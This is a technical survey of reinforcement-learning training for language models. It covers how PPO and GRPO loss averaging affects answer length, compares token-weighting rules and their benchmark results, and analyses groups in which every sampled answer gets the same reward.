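*R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 GSM8K problems at an early and a later stage of GRPO training. Wrong answers lengthened from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. But this gap can widen even if no answer to any particular problem gets longer. As a model improves, it starts to solve the easier problems it used to fail, so the remaining failures come from harder problems with longer answers, which can raise the average length of wrong answers.

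### Negative rewards in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues offer a different theory, in which negative rewards drive the growth. PPO usually credits each token with the value model's later prediction errors, multiplied by a factor λ for every token in between. If the predictions stay flat until the end, only the final error R matters, and a token l places before the end gets an advantage of λˡR. With λ = 0.95, these advantages add up to about 20R for any long answer. Averaged over T tokens, this is

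$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l=0}^{T-1}\lambda^{l}R\approx\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

or 0.2R for 100 tokens and 0.02R for 1,000. When R is negative, a longer answer has a lower average loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

The 1/T in this result comes from averaging over the answer's tokens, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code, so the two theories agree on this part. But a λ below 1 has a separate effect that would remain even if the trainer summed the token losses. The penalty falls almost entirely on the last few dozen tokens, which include the decision to stop, and barely reaches the earlier decisions to keep writing, so the model can learn to put off the ending. GRPO doesn't have this effect, because all tokens in an answer share one advantage. Fatemi and colleagues observe that with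 λ = 1, which also spreads the penalty evenly, PPO may not produce long answers even when the model always fails.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, and GRPO's division by length leaves a multiplier of A/|y| on each token's gradient, where A is the advantage and |y| is the answer's length. One objection to Liu and colleagues' explanation for GRPO is that a longer answer increases both the sum over tokens and the number it is divided by. This is true of the value of the loss, but it doesn't remove the multiplier from the gradient.

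Their own argument for GRPO is that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends the answer, which encourages the model to continue. But it also lowers the probability of every other token, including those the model chose instead of stopping. Suppose a model stops with probability q after each token, so its mean answer length is 1/q. An answer of L tokens with advantage A then changes the log-odds of stopping by an amount proportional to A(1 − qL). With q = 0.01, a wrong answer of 50 tokens makes stopping less likely, with a weight of 0.5, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens makes it more likely, with a weight of 9. Over many answers these effects cancel, unless length and correctness are related. Dividing by length shrinks the weights to 0.01 and 0.009, so the long answer's effect no longer outweighs the short one's. In this example, a negative advantage lengthens answers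 because of the division, as Liu and colleagues claimed.

The experiments in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* test the theory only in part. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer and the loss fell. The falling loss is weak evidence of why the answers grew, because averaging a fixed penalty over more tokens lowers the loss whatever the cause of the extra length. With GRPO, the same problems produced no advantage, and answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the KL term.

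Training on AIME problems that the model solved 16% to 38% of the time raised accuracy and shortened answers under both PPO and GRPO. This is further evidence that GRPO's length division does not always make answers longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong answers together gives longer outputs than training on right answers alone. Both theories predict this, so the result is not evidence for one over the other.

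### Growth on problems the model already solves

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that answers also lengthen on prompts where the whole group is correct. Every advantage is then zero, so neither the length division nor any benefit from longer reasoning can act on those prompts directly. Words typical of extended reasoning became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, with the larger increase on the hard ones. The paper concludes that the model learns to reason at greater length on hard problems and then does the same on easy ones, because the same parameters produce both. This explains how the growth spreads, but it could start either because longer reasoning helps on hard problems or because the division reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers there.

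The strongest evidence that answers can grow without the per-answer division comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Its training used a token-level loss, which does not give the tokens of long answers a smaller weight. Answers still grew, including on simple questions that the model got right at the first attempt. The researchers call this "length inertia" and suggest that a token-level loss itself favours length, because it gives longer answers more total weight. In one set-up, length rose quickly while the reward did not improve. Requiring the answer to end straight after its closing tag stopped the model from adding meaningless text there.

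Answers can shrink even with the division by length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train a model to answer questions about sound, and the model's answers shrank almost to nothing. The paper infers that the model could earn the reward for a correct final answer without writing out any reasoning. When the paper added a reward for reasoning quality but left out its length penalty, answers grew without limit.

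## Ways of averaging the loss over tokens

A trainer that stops dividing each answer's loss by its own length still has to combine thousands of token losses into one number. The available rules differ in how much weight they give each token. On fresh answers, and leaving out the KL term, every rule produces an update for one prompt of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i\,A_i\,s_i$$

where A is an answer's advantage, s is the gradient of its log-probability, and c is the weight on each of its tokens. The answer's total weight is c times its length.

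### Four rules

GRPO averages the loss within each answer and then over answers:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}$$

Every answer has the same total weight, 1/G.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University replaced this rule in *DAPO* (2025) with a "token-level" loss, a single mean over all the tokens in the group:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}|y_j|}$$

They argue that GRPO's rule makes it harder to learn from good long answers and fails to penalize gibberish and repetition in bad long answers. Their formula averages the loss over the tokens in one group, but a trainer can also average over the whole batch, as in the code that Verma prints.

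Dr. GRPO adds up the token losses and divides by a constant M:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{G\,M}$$

Liu and colleagues suggest the generation limit, the largest number of tokens the model may write, as the constant.

The fourth rule adjusts itself during training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, start from the token mean and multiply each answer's weight by a factor f, which depends on the answer's length relative to the rest of the group:

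$$h_i=1+r\,\frac{|y_i|-\mathrm{mean}(|y|)}{\mathrm{std}(|y|)},\qquad f_i=G\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\big(h^{\lambda}\big)_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{f_i}{\sum_j|y_j|}$$

The softmax makes the factors positive and makes them add up to G. The constant r, which is 1/9 in the experiments, limits how far h can move from 1. A positive λ gives more weight to long answers, and a negative λ gives more weight to short ones. Training starts at λ = 0, where the rule is the plain token mean, and then updates λ by gradient descent together with the model.

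### One group of four answers

Suppose a group has two right answers, of 200 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 400 and 1,000 tokens. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the generation limit is 2,000 tokens. Each cell gives the weight per token, in thousandths, and then the weight of the whole answer:

| Rule | Right, 200 | Right, 400 | Wrong, 400 | Wrong, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean within each answer (GRPO) | 1.25 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
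| Mean over the group's tokens (DAPO) | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Fixed constant of 2,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.13 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| λ-GRPO with λ = −1 | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.20 | 0.51 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.42 |

The token mean and the constant give the four answers the same relative weights, with half the total going to the longest answer. λ-GRPO stays close to the token mean at λ = −1. λ would have to fall to about −5.8 to match GRPO's fivefold difference in weight between tokens in the shortest and longest answers.

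The table also explains why papers disagree about which rule has a length bias. Verma compares whole answers and warns that long ones dominate under the token mean. *ARLArena* (2026), a comparison of training methods for agents, looks at individual tokens and describes GRPO's rule as biased towards short answers. The plain policy gradient gives every token of every answer the same weight, so by that standard only GRPO's rule and λ-GRPO distort the relative weights of tokens within a group.

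### Prompts with long answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues left Dr. GRPO out of their experiments because, as a way of averaging, it differs from DAPO's group token mean only by a factor that is constant within a group. But that factor is proportional to the group's mean answer length, so it varies between prompts. If a second prompt has the same rewards but answers ten times as long, the group token mean gives each of its tokens a weight of 0.05 thousandths, compared with 0.5 thousandths for the first prompt. If harder prompts have longer answers, the group token mean therefore reduces their weight relative to the plain policy gradient.

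Averaging over the whole batch removes this difference because all tokens in the batch share one divisor. The prompt with long answers then has 91% of the total weight instead of half. But the divisor still changes between steps. If the average answer doubles in length during training, the weight per token halves, much as if the learning rate had fallen. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids both the difference within a batch and the change between steps.

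*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) divides the loss by a fixed constant when training a vision model to find many objects in one image. The model's output gets longer as it reports more objects, and early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. The paper argues that dividing by output length, as GRPO does, would strengthen the push towards these shorter outputs and teach the model to report fewer objects.

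### Step size and noise

The constant also sets the size of the update. In the group of four, dividing by the limit of 2,000 instead of the total token count makes the update a quarter as large. With the 20,480-token limit that DAPO's researchers used, it would be about 1/41 as large. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work but change the size of the gradient. With plain gradient descent, changing the constant would require a new learning rate. The constant matters less with Adam, but if the trainer also caps the gradient's size, it affects which gradients are capped.

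Long answers also add more noise to the gradient. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the squared deviation of an answer's gradient from the average grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. If this holds for the group of four, the 1,000-token answer would account for half of the noise variance under the token mean or the constant divisor, but only 9% under GRPO's rule. The noise would be 17% larger, relative to the expected size of the update, without the per-answer division.

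This calculation assumes that answers of every length have the same expected gradient. He and colleagues use the assumption to derive the unbiased rule with the least variance:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{|y_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j |y_j|^{-\alpha}}$$

This rule is the same as Dr. GRPO's when α = 0 and has the least variance when α = 1. But at α = 1, the weights within a group are GRPO's weights times a common factor, so the 1,000-token wrong answer still gets only 40% of the per-token penalty of the 400-token one. The rule is unbiased only if an answer's length is unrelated to its gradient, and in that case GRPO's division by length would change only the step size. When wrong answers are longer than right ones, this assumption fails and the bias toward long wrong answers remains.

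### Balancing right and wrong answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to the token mean for a different reason. In the group of four, wrong answers get 70% of the weight because they are longer, so the update pushes harder against wrong answers than towards right ones. They instead average the loss separately over the tokens of the right answers and those of the wrong answers, then weight the two means by the number of answers in each set. Each token of a right answer gets a weight of 0.83 thousandths and each token of a wrong one 0.36, so right and wrong answers each get half the total weight. Unlike GRPO's rule, this method gives two wrong answers of different lengths the same penalty per token.

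Whether the token mean is unbalanced depends on which token positions we consider. At the first token, which every answer has, the token mean's weights times the advantages add up to zero. The sum there is +0.95 thousandths under balanced aggregation and +1 thousandth under GRPO's rule. The plain policy gradient requires balance at each position, so the 70% share does not depart from it.

Huang and colleagues support their objection by showing that the logged loss stayed well above zero under the token mean and close to zero under the other two rules. The arithmetic alone would produce this pattern. On fresh answers, the loss in the group of four is +0.4 under the token mean and 0 under the other two. The log therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer, but not that the extra length harmed training.

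*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the same objection but changes the advantages instead. Before rescaling, it subtracts their mean over tokens rather than over answers, which turns +1 and −1 into +1.4 and −0.6 in this group.

### What λ responds to

λ-GRPO is meant to find the best weighting for the data, but the gradient that updates λ measures something narrower. On fresh answers, the value of the objective is the sum of each answer's total weight times its advantage. Moving weight from wrong answers to right ones raises this value even if the model's answers stay the same. In the group of four it is −0.40 at λ = 0 and −0.31 at λ = −1.

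So λ falls when right answers are shorter than wrong ones and rises when they are longer. Wrong answers are usually longer, which moves λ towards GRPO's rule and weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. The gradient does not compare how much the model would learn under different weightings. The method may still help in practice, but the gradient gives no reason to expect it to find the best λ.

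### Length penalties and truncated answers

An averaging rule can change how strongly an update raises or lowers an answer's probability, but not the direction, because the weights are always positive. A length penalty can change the direction because it alters the reward, which can turn a positive advantage negative. DAPO includes a length penalty called "soft overlong punishment", which in the researchers' runs was zero up to 16,384 tokens and rose steadily to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earned 0.5 instead of 1. If the other answers in its group were correct and short, its advantage was negative and the update made it less likely.

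DAPO also tests "overlong filtering", which leaves answers that hit the length limit out of the loss. This avoids penalizing sound reasoning that was cut off, but it also spares answers that ramble. He et al. tested filtering and the soft punishment on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and neither helped. Filtering produced the longest answers, and the soft punishment produced the shortest.

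*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering helped an 8-billion-parameter model substantially when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less when it was 20,000. At the higher limit, many of the excluded answers were repetitive or never-ending.

### Experiments that change only the averaging

DAPO's researchers added the token-level loss to a run that already had several other changes. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 41 to 42, and they valued the change more for making training stable. Later papers compared the rules with the same advantages and data:

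| Source | Model and task | Mean within each answer | Token mean | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, CountDown | 81.1% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, CountDown | 82.7% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 57.3% | 57.8% | 57.6% |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 35.9% | 36.5% | |
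| | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 42.8% | 42.6% | |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 51.8% | 51.9% | |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | |

He et al. report each run's best test score, while Huang et al.'s figures here come from the last training step. DAPO-17k and Polaris are sets of training problems.

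On mathematics, the first two papers found differences of less than one point. On CountDown, the constant did worst at both sizes. Answers there often ran past the length limit, and He and colleagues think these long answers dominated the gradient under the token mean and the constant. Runs with those two rules typically showed spikes in entropy (the randomness of the model's word choices), often alongside sudden drops in accuracy. All the rules used the same learning rate, although the constant gives smaller gradients.

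He and colleagues' own rule, with α = 1, scored 84.7% on CountDown with the smaller model and 82.1% with the larger. With the smaller model, it beat GRPO's rule by 3.6 points. Both rules assign the same relative weights to long and short answers to the same prompt, so the gain must come from how much weight each prompt or training step receives, or from chance.

λ-GRPO averaged 37.8%, 43.8% and 53.5% on the three models, between 1.0 and 1.9 points above GRPO. Answers were short, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and average lengths under the three rules ended up within a few dozen tokens of one another. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models and mathematics.

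Balanced aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of Huang and colleagues' four settings. Its largest lead was on Qwen3-1.7B with DAPO-17k, where it scored 47.0%. It had the best peak accuracy in only two settings, so its main advantage was a smaller decline late in training.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the token mean works better when answer lengths vary widely, and that GRPO's rule works better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Answer lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the length gap between right and wrong answers was larger for Qwen3-1.7B. The final scores fit this account in three of the four settings.

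*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* reports a similar split. The base version of Qwen3-8B learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the token mean, especially on hard problems, while the instruction-tuned version did better on most datasets with GRPO's rule. The paper attributes this to the tuned model's more stable reasoning. Differences in the spread of response lengths could also explain it, since Nohara and colleagues measured a much wider spread in a base model than in a distilled one.

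The largest differences come from *ARLArena*, which trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on tasks with many turns. The trainer split each attempt into single turns, so GRPO's rule gave every turn the same weight. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the success rate was 72.6% with GRPO's rule and 62.4% with the token mean. The token mean did better in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (83.9% against 68.7%) and on AIME problems solved with tools (50.0% against 27.6%). The researchers built the test bed with the token mean as the default, which may have favoured that rule.

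Few studies compare averaging the loss over the tokens in each group with averaging it over the tokens in the whole batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared them using an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and fitted a curve to each run to estimate the pass rate it would eventually reach. The group mean had a higher estimate than the batch mean or GRPO's rule, even though it gives each token less weight when a prompt's answers are long. The error of such estimates was about 0.02, based on three repeat runs of the paper's final recipe, so a smaller lead could be due to chance.

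## Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. If all eight answers earn 1, their mean is 1, and subtracting it from each reward leaves 0. The result is the same if all eight earn 0. Dr. GRPO uses this difference as the advantage. GRPO also divides it by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, so the advantage is still 0. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven answers, which equals the reward of the answer being scored, so it gives 0 too. Every averaging rule multiplies these advantages by weights, so none of them can produce an update from such a group.

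The update is zero because the baseline is computed from the group's own rewards. With a fixed baseline of 0.1, eight wrong answers would each get an advantage of −0.1, and the update would make all of them less likely.

### How often groups are unanimous

The model samples its answers independently, so all G are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G:

$$P(\text{unanimous})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

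| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 52.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

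For prompts of moderate difficulty, groups in which every answer gets the same reward quickly become rare as group size increases. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, more than half of groups still have identical rewards even with 64 answers per group.

How often this happens in training depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts. They also drew smaller groups directly from the logged attempts. The last column below applies the formula's rates to a trainer that samples 2,048 answers per step:

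| Group size | Unanimous, formula | Unanimous, drawn from the log | Mixed groups per 2,048 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 59% | 210 of 512 |
| 8 | 44% | 43% | 143 of 256 |
| 16 | 32% | 30% | 87 of 128 |
| 32 | 23% | | 49 of 64 |
| 64 | 17% | | 27 of 32 |

In 64 attempts at each problem, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Under the formula, these 11.2% produce unanimous groups at any group size. Bay and Yearick call them irreducible, which is too strong, because the model has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem with a true success rate of 1%.

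The formula also overestimates the rate for large groups. It uses the logged success rates in place of the true ones, but logged rates scatter around the true rates, so too many problems appear close to 0 or 1. The log has 64 attempts per problem, which make a single group of 64. Of these groups, 11.2% are unanimous, while the formula gives 17%.

The share of unanimous groups also changes as the model improves. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, where each prompt has its own parameter, it rose towards 100% as the prompts approached a success rate of 1. DAPO reports that in a real run, the share of prompts the model answered correctly every time also rose, but levelled off below 100%. Bay and Yearick can reproduce the shape of that curve from the Big-Math data, but a generic levelling-off curve fits it better, so the match is weak evidence about the cause.

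Real training runs can have even more unanimous groups than one would estimate from Big-Math. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to call external tools. Only about 20% of prompts produced groups with any difference in reward, and in many of the others every answer earned the maximum. The researchers had already filtered their data, and for the single-turn tasks this included removing prompts that were too easy or too hard for a model.

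### What unanimous groups cost

The most obvious problem with these groups is wasted sampling. At the Big-Math rate for groups of eight, 44% of the model's answers produce no reward gradient. Running the update on these answers also wastes computation, and this could be most of the waste, since updates in the tool-calling runs took three to five times as much computation as sampling. The waste also recurs on the same prompts. For most of training, a prompt that gave an all-correct group gave another in the next pass through the data more than 80% of the time in the single-turn runs and more than 90% in the multi-turn runs.

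Each batch also contains fewer useful prompts than its nominal size, which makes the gradient noisier. In the one-parameter model from earlier, with RLOO advantages and groups of eight, the update from a prompt with a 50% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.19 times its mean. At a 5% success rate, the figure is 1.47, but it falls to 0.26 when only mixed groups are counted, so nearly all the noise at 5% comes from whether the group happens to be mixed. In a language model, the gradients of individual answers add further noise.

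Larger groups reduce the share of unanimous groups, but on a fixed budget they also reduce the number of prompts. In the table above, moving from groups of four to groups of 64 doubles the share of mixed groups and cuts their number from 210 to 27. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* gives a formula for this trade-off. If each step uses B prompts with G answers each, the mean squared error of the RLOO gradient is

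$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Here c₁ measures how much the gradients of different prompts vary, while c₂ and c₃ reflect variation among answers to the same prompt. With the total BG fixed, raising G increases the first term, leaves the second unchanged and shrinks the third. The error is smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). This optimum shifted during training in the paper's measurements on GSM8K and three synthetic tasks. A trainer who chose G only to avoid unanimous groups would generally set it above the optimum.

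If the objective includes a KL term, a group with identical rewards contributes only that term's gradient. This gradient is zero at the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference model. Later, it pulls the model back towards the reference, which counteracts what the model has learned from groups with mixed rewards.

### Training on prompts without a reward gradient

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used GRPO to train on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts at each. The advantages vanished, and the researchers conclude that the KL term dominated the update. Their default settings were groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

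When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages must be zero, so the run mainly confirms that such problems keep producing identical rewards during training. The researchers describe these problems as restraining the model rather than improving it. This restraint may sometimes be harmful, since Fatemi and colleagues blamed the KL term when their model's answers became much shorter on problems it never solved.

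A broader experiment in the same paper split the MATH training problems by the results of the base model's first eight attempts. The researchers then trained on each subset separately. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
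| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |
| Some of the eight right | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| All eight right | 33.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| All eight wrong | 31.9% | 35.5% | 19.7% |

Removing the problems with unanimous results did no harm, but it may not have helped either. The gains over the full set are at most one point, and solving one more problem on AIME 2024 raises the average by 0.67 points.

Training on problems that the base model solved eight times out of eight still improved the Qwen models, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's score by almost seven points. A prompt that produces a group with identical rewards can produce a mixed group the next time it is sampled. For example, a problem with a 95% success rate gives an all-correct group of eight about two times in three and a mixed group otherwise.

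The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, including ten that the base model had failed eight times. On three of the ten, the model never earned a reward, and its MATH-500 score stayed within about a point of the base model's 64.0%. On the other seven, it eventually learned to get the answer, and its MATH-500 scores ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%. The researchers attribute the damage from some problems to rewards for shortcuts and accidental successes, which do not occur in an all-wrong group.

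### The group mean in mixed groups

Unanimous groups also affect how we should read the groups that remain. For a hard prompt, the groups with no correct answer are the ones with the lowest mean reward. Leaving them out raises the average of the rest. Yang and colleagues derive the size of this effect. An all-wrong group adds nothing to the expected value of k/G, and an all-correct one adds 1, so removing both and dividing by the probability of a mixed group gives

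$$\mathbb{E}\big[k/G\mid\text{mixed}\big]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

For G = 8 and p = 0.1, this gives about 0.1/0.570, the group mean of 0.176 from the earlier example, which overstates the success rate by 0.076. For p = 0.9, it gives 0.824, which understates the success rate by the same amount. At p = 0.5, all-correct and all-wrong groups are equally likely, so the error disappears.

If p is below 1/8, the group mean in a mixed group of eight is always too high, because the lowest value it can take is 1/8. The next table compares the mean-centred advantages in mixed groups with their targets, which are the rewards minus the true p:

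| Success rate p | Group mean | Right answer, target | Right answer, average | Wrong answer, target | Wrong answer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.149 | +0.95 | +0.83 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.176 | +0.90 | +0.79 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | +0.50 | +0.44 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.824 | +0.10 | +0.17 | −0.90 | −0.79 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and penalizes wrong answers on easy prompts too lightly. Both shortfalls are real, but each is about an eighth of its target, nearly the same proportion as at p = 0.5, because almost all of it comes from the harmless factor (G − 1)/G. Selecting mixed groups mainly inflates the advantages of the common answers.

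### Why the error does not bias the gradient

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the error disappears when averaged over all groups. At p = 0.1, 57% of groups have mixed rewards, with an average of 0.176. Nearly all the other groups average 0, so the overall average is 0.1.

RLOO's gradient averages exactly ∇p over all groups, and unanimous groups contribute nothing to it. The mixed groups, which are 57% of the total, must therefore average ∇p/0.57, or about 1.76 times the true gradient. With the group mean as the baseline, the factor is 7/8 of that, or 1.54. So a mixed group from a hard prompt produces too large an update on average, which makes up for the groups that produce none.

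Using the true p instead of the group mean only in mixed groups, while leaving unanimous groups at zero, would introduce a small bias, because an all-wrong group also produces an update when the baseline is the true p. At p = 0.1, each answer in such a group has an advantage of −0.1, and the update averages 0.11 times ∇p. These groups occur 43% of the time and supply about 5% of the total gradient. The trainer would lose that 5% at p = 0.1 but less than 1% at p = 0.5, so it would slightly underweight the hard prompt.

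In practice, a trainer sees only k, not p. One correct answer in eight can come from a prompt with a 5% success rate or from one with a 30% success rate that had an unlucky group. Yang and colleagues took 50 MATH problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct answer in eight, then sampled 128 answers to each. The success rate was below 1/8 on only 24 of them. On 50 such problems from DAPO's training set, it was below 1/8 on 15. So the group mean was not too high for most of these problems, although it is too high on average for any given hard prompt.

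With division by σ, the large-group formula gives a right answer an advantage of +3 at p = 0.1, but the average in mixed groups of eight is about +2.09. Yang and colleagues count this gap as a bias that the division fails to remove. The same effect softens GRPO's difficulty weights in small groups, so it is a fault only if the goal is the large-group arcsine objective.

### Reweighting the advantages with HA-DW

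Yang and colleagues propose to correct the error with history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). The method keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall success rate and moves it after each batch towards the share of correct answers in that batch. It moves faster when C has recently been unstable. HA-DW then multiplies each advantage by

$$\Phi=\lambda\,e^{\pm|k/G-C|}$$

where λ is a constant, set to 1.3 in the best run. If the group's success rate is below C, the sign is plus for right answers and minus for wrong ones. If it is above C, the signs are reversed. The method leaves unanimous groups at zero.

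Suppose C is 0.5 and one of eight answers is correct. The correct answer's advantage is multiplied by 1.89 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.89. This changes GRPO's +2.65 and −0.38 to about +5.00 and −0.34. If seven answers are correct, the one wrong answer gets the larger multiplier.

This multiplier increases the difficulty weight at both ends of the scale. Right answers to a prompt have an average gradient of ∇p/p and wrong ones −∇p/(1 − p), so the rarer kind of answer counts for more, and HA-DW strengthens exactly that kind. The table gives a prompt's weight relative to one with a 50% success rate, ignoring length and clipping:

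| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| HA-DW, groups of 8, C = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| HA-DW, groups of 8, C = 0.7 | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| GRPO, large-group limit | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With C at 0.5, HA-DW restores nearly all the difficulty weighting that GRPO loses in small groups. This corrects the estimate towards the arcsine objective, but relative to mean reward it adds weight to prompts that already had too much. A prompt with a 90% success rate gains weight in both examples, although Yang and colleagues say the method reduces the exploitation of easy prompts. It gains weight because the stronger penalty on its rare wrong answers outweighs the weaker reward for its right ones.

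### Whether the gains support the theory

Yang and colleagues added the method to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The settings list filtering as off in every run, so the DAPO baseline apparently lacked dynamic sampling. Over five seeds with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was 2.3 points, far more than the variation between runs. On MATH-500, the improvement came from the two hardest levels.

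Further runs on Qwen3-4B-Base help to separate the possible causes:

| Training | GRPO | With HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, groups of 8 | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Groups of 16 | 47.0% | |
| C fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | | 48.1%, 47.8%, 48.0% |
| HA-DW on hard prompts only | | 48.2% |
| λ = 1 instead of 1.3 | | 47.4% |
| Equal budget of 120 million sampled tokens | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Flipped rewards on some hard prompts | 43.5% | 44.1% |

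The run with an equal token budget shows that HA-DW's longer answers do not explain most of its gain. The run with groups of 16 is the strongest evidence against the theory. At p = 0.1, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 reduces the error in the group mean from 0.076 to 0.023, but accuracy rose by only half a point. If the error were the main problem, larger groups should have recovered much of HA-DW's gain.

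The history matters less than the method's name suggests, since fixing C at 0.5 still achieved 1.3 of the 2.2 points. With C fixed, the multiplier depends only on k and the kind of answer. This version has no information about the true success rate beyond what GRPO already uses, so it can only change how much different groups count. Applying the method to hard prompts alone achieved 1.7 points.

The effect of λ is harder to explain. It multiplies every advantage equally, so it cannot change the balance between prompts. The runs had no KL term, so λ could not change the weight of the reward relative to a KL penalty, and the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a constant multiplier. Even so, average accuracy varied between 46.5% and 48.7% as λ went from 0.5 to 2. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable λ reduces the error, but the suitable range depends on the prompt and the group, so the theorem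 does not justify using one value for all prompts and groups. They did not report results for GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.3, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the constant alone.

Extra weight on hard prompts therefore explains the results better than correcting a bias does, though the division by σ makes the two explanations hard to separate. Comparing HA-DW with a simpler reweighting, such as MaxRL's division by the group mean, would test this. The extra weight also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. Flipping the rewards of some hard prompts lowered GRPO's score by 3.0 points and HA-DW's by 4.6, which reduced HA-DW's lead to only 0.6.

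## Discarding and replacing unanimous groups

A trainer can throw out unanimous groups and sample more prompts until enough mixed groups have arrived. *DAPO* calls this dynamic sampling, and later methods for choosing prompts usually take it as the baseline to beat. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample G answers to each from the current model.
2. Check every answer.
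3. Discard each group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and add the remaining groups to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, go back to step 1 and draw more prompts.
5. Otherwise, compute the advantages and update the model.

The model stays fixed until the buffer is full, so all N groups come from the same version of it. The rule discards only the group, so a prompt whose eight answers were all wrong stays in the training set and is sampled again on the next pass.

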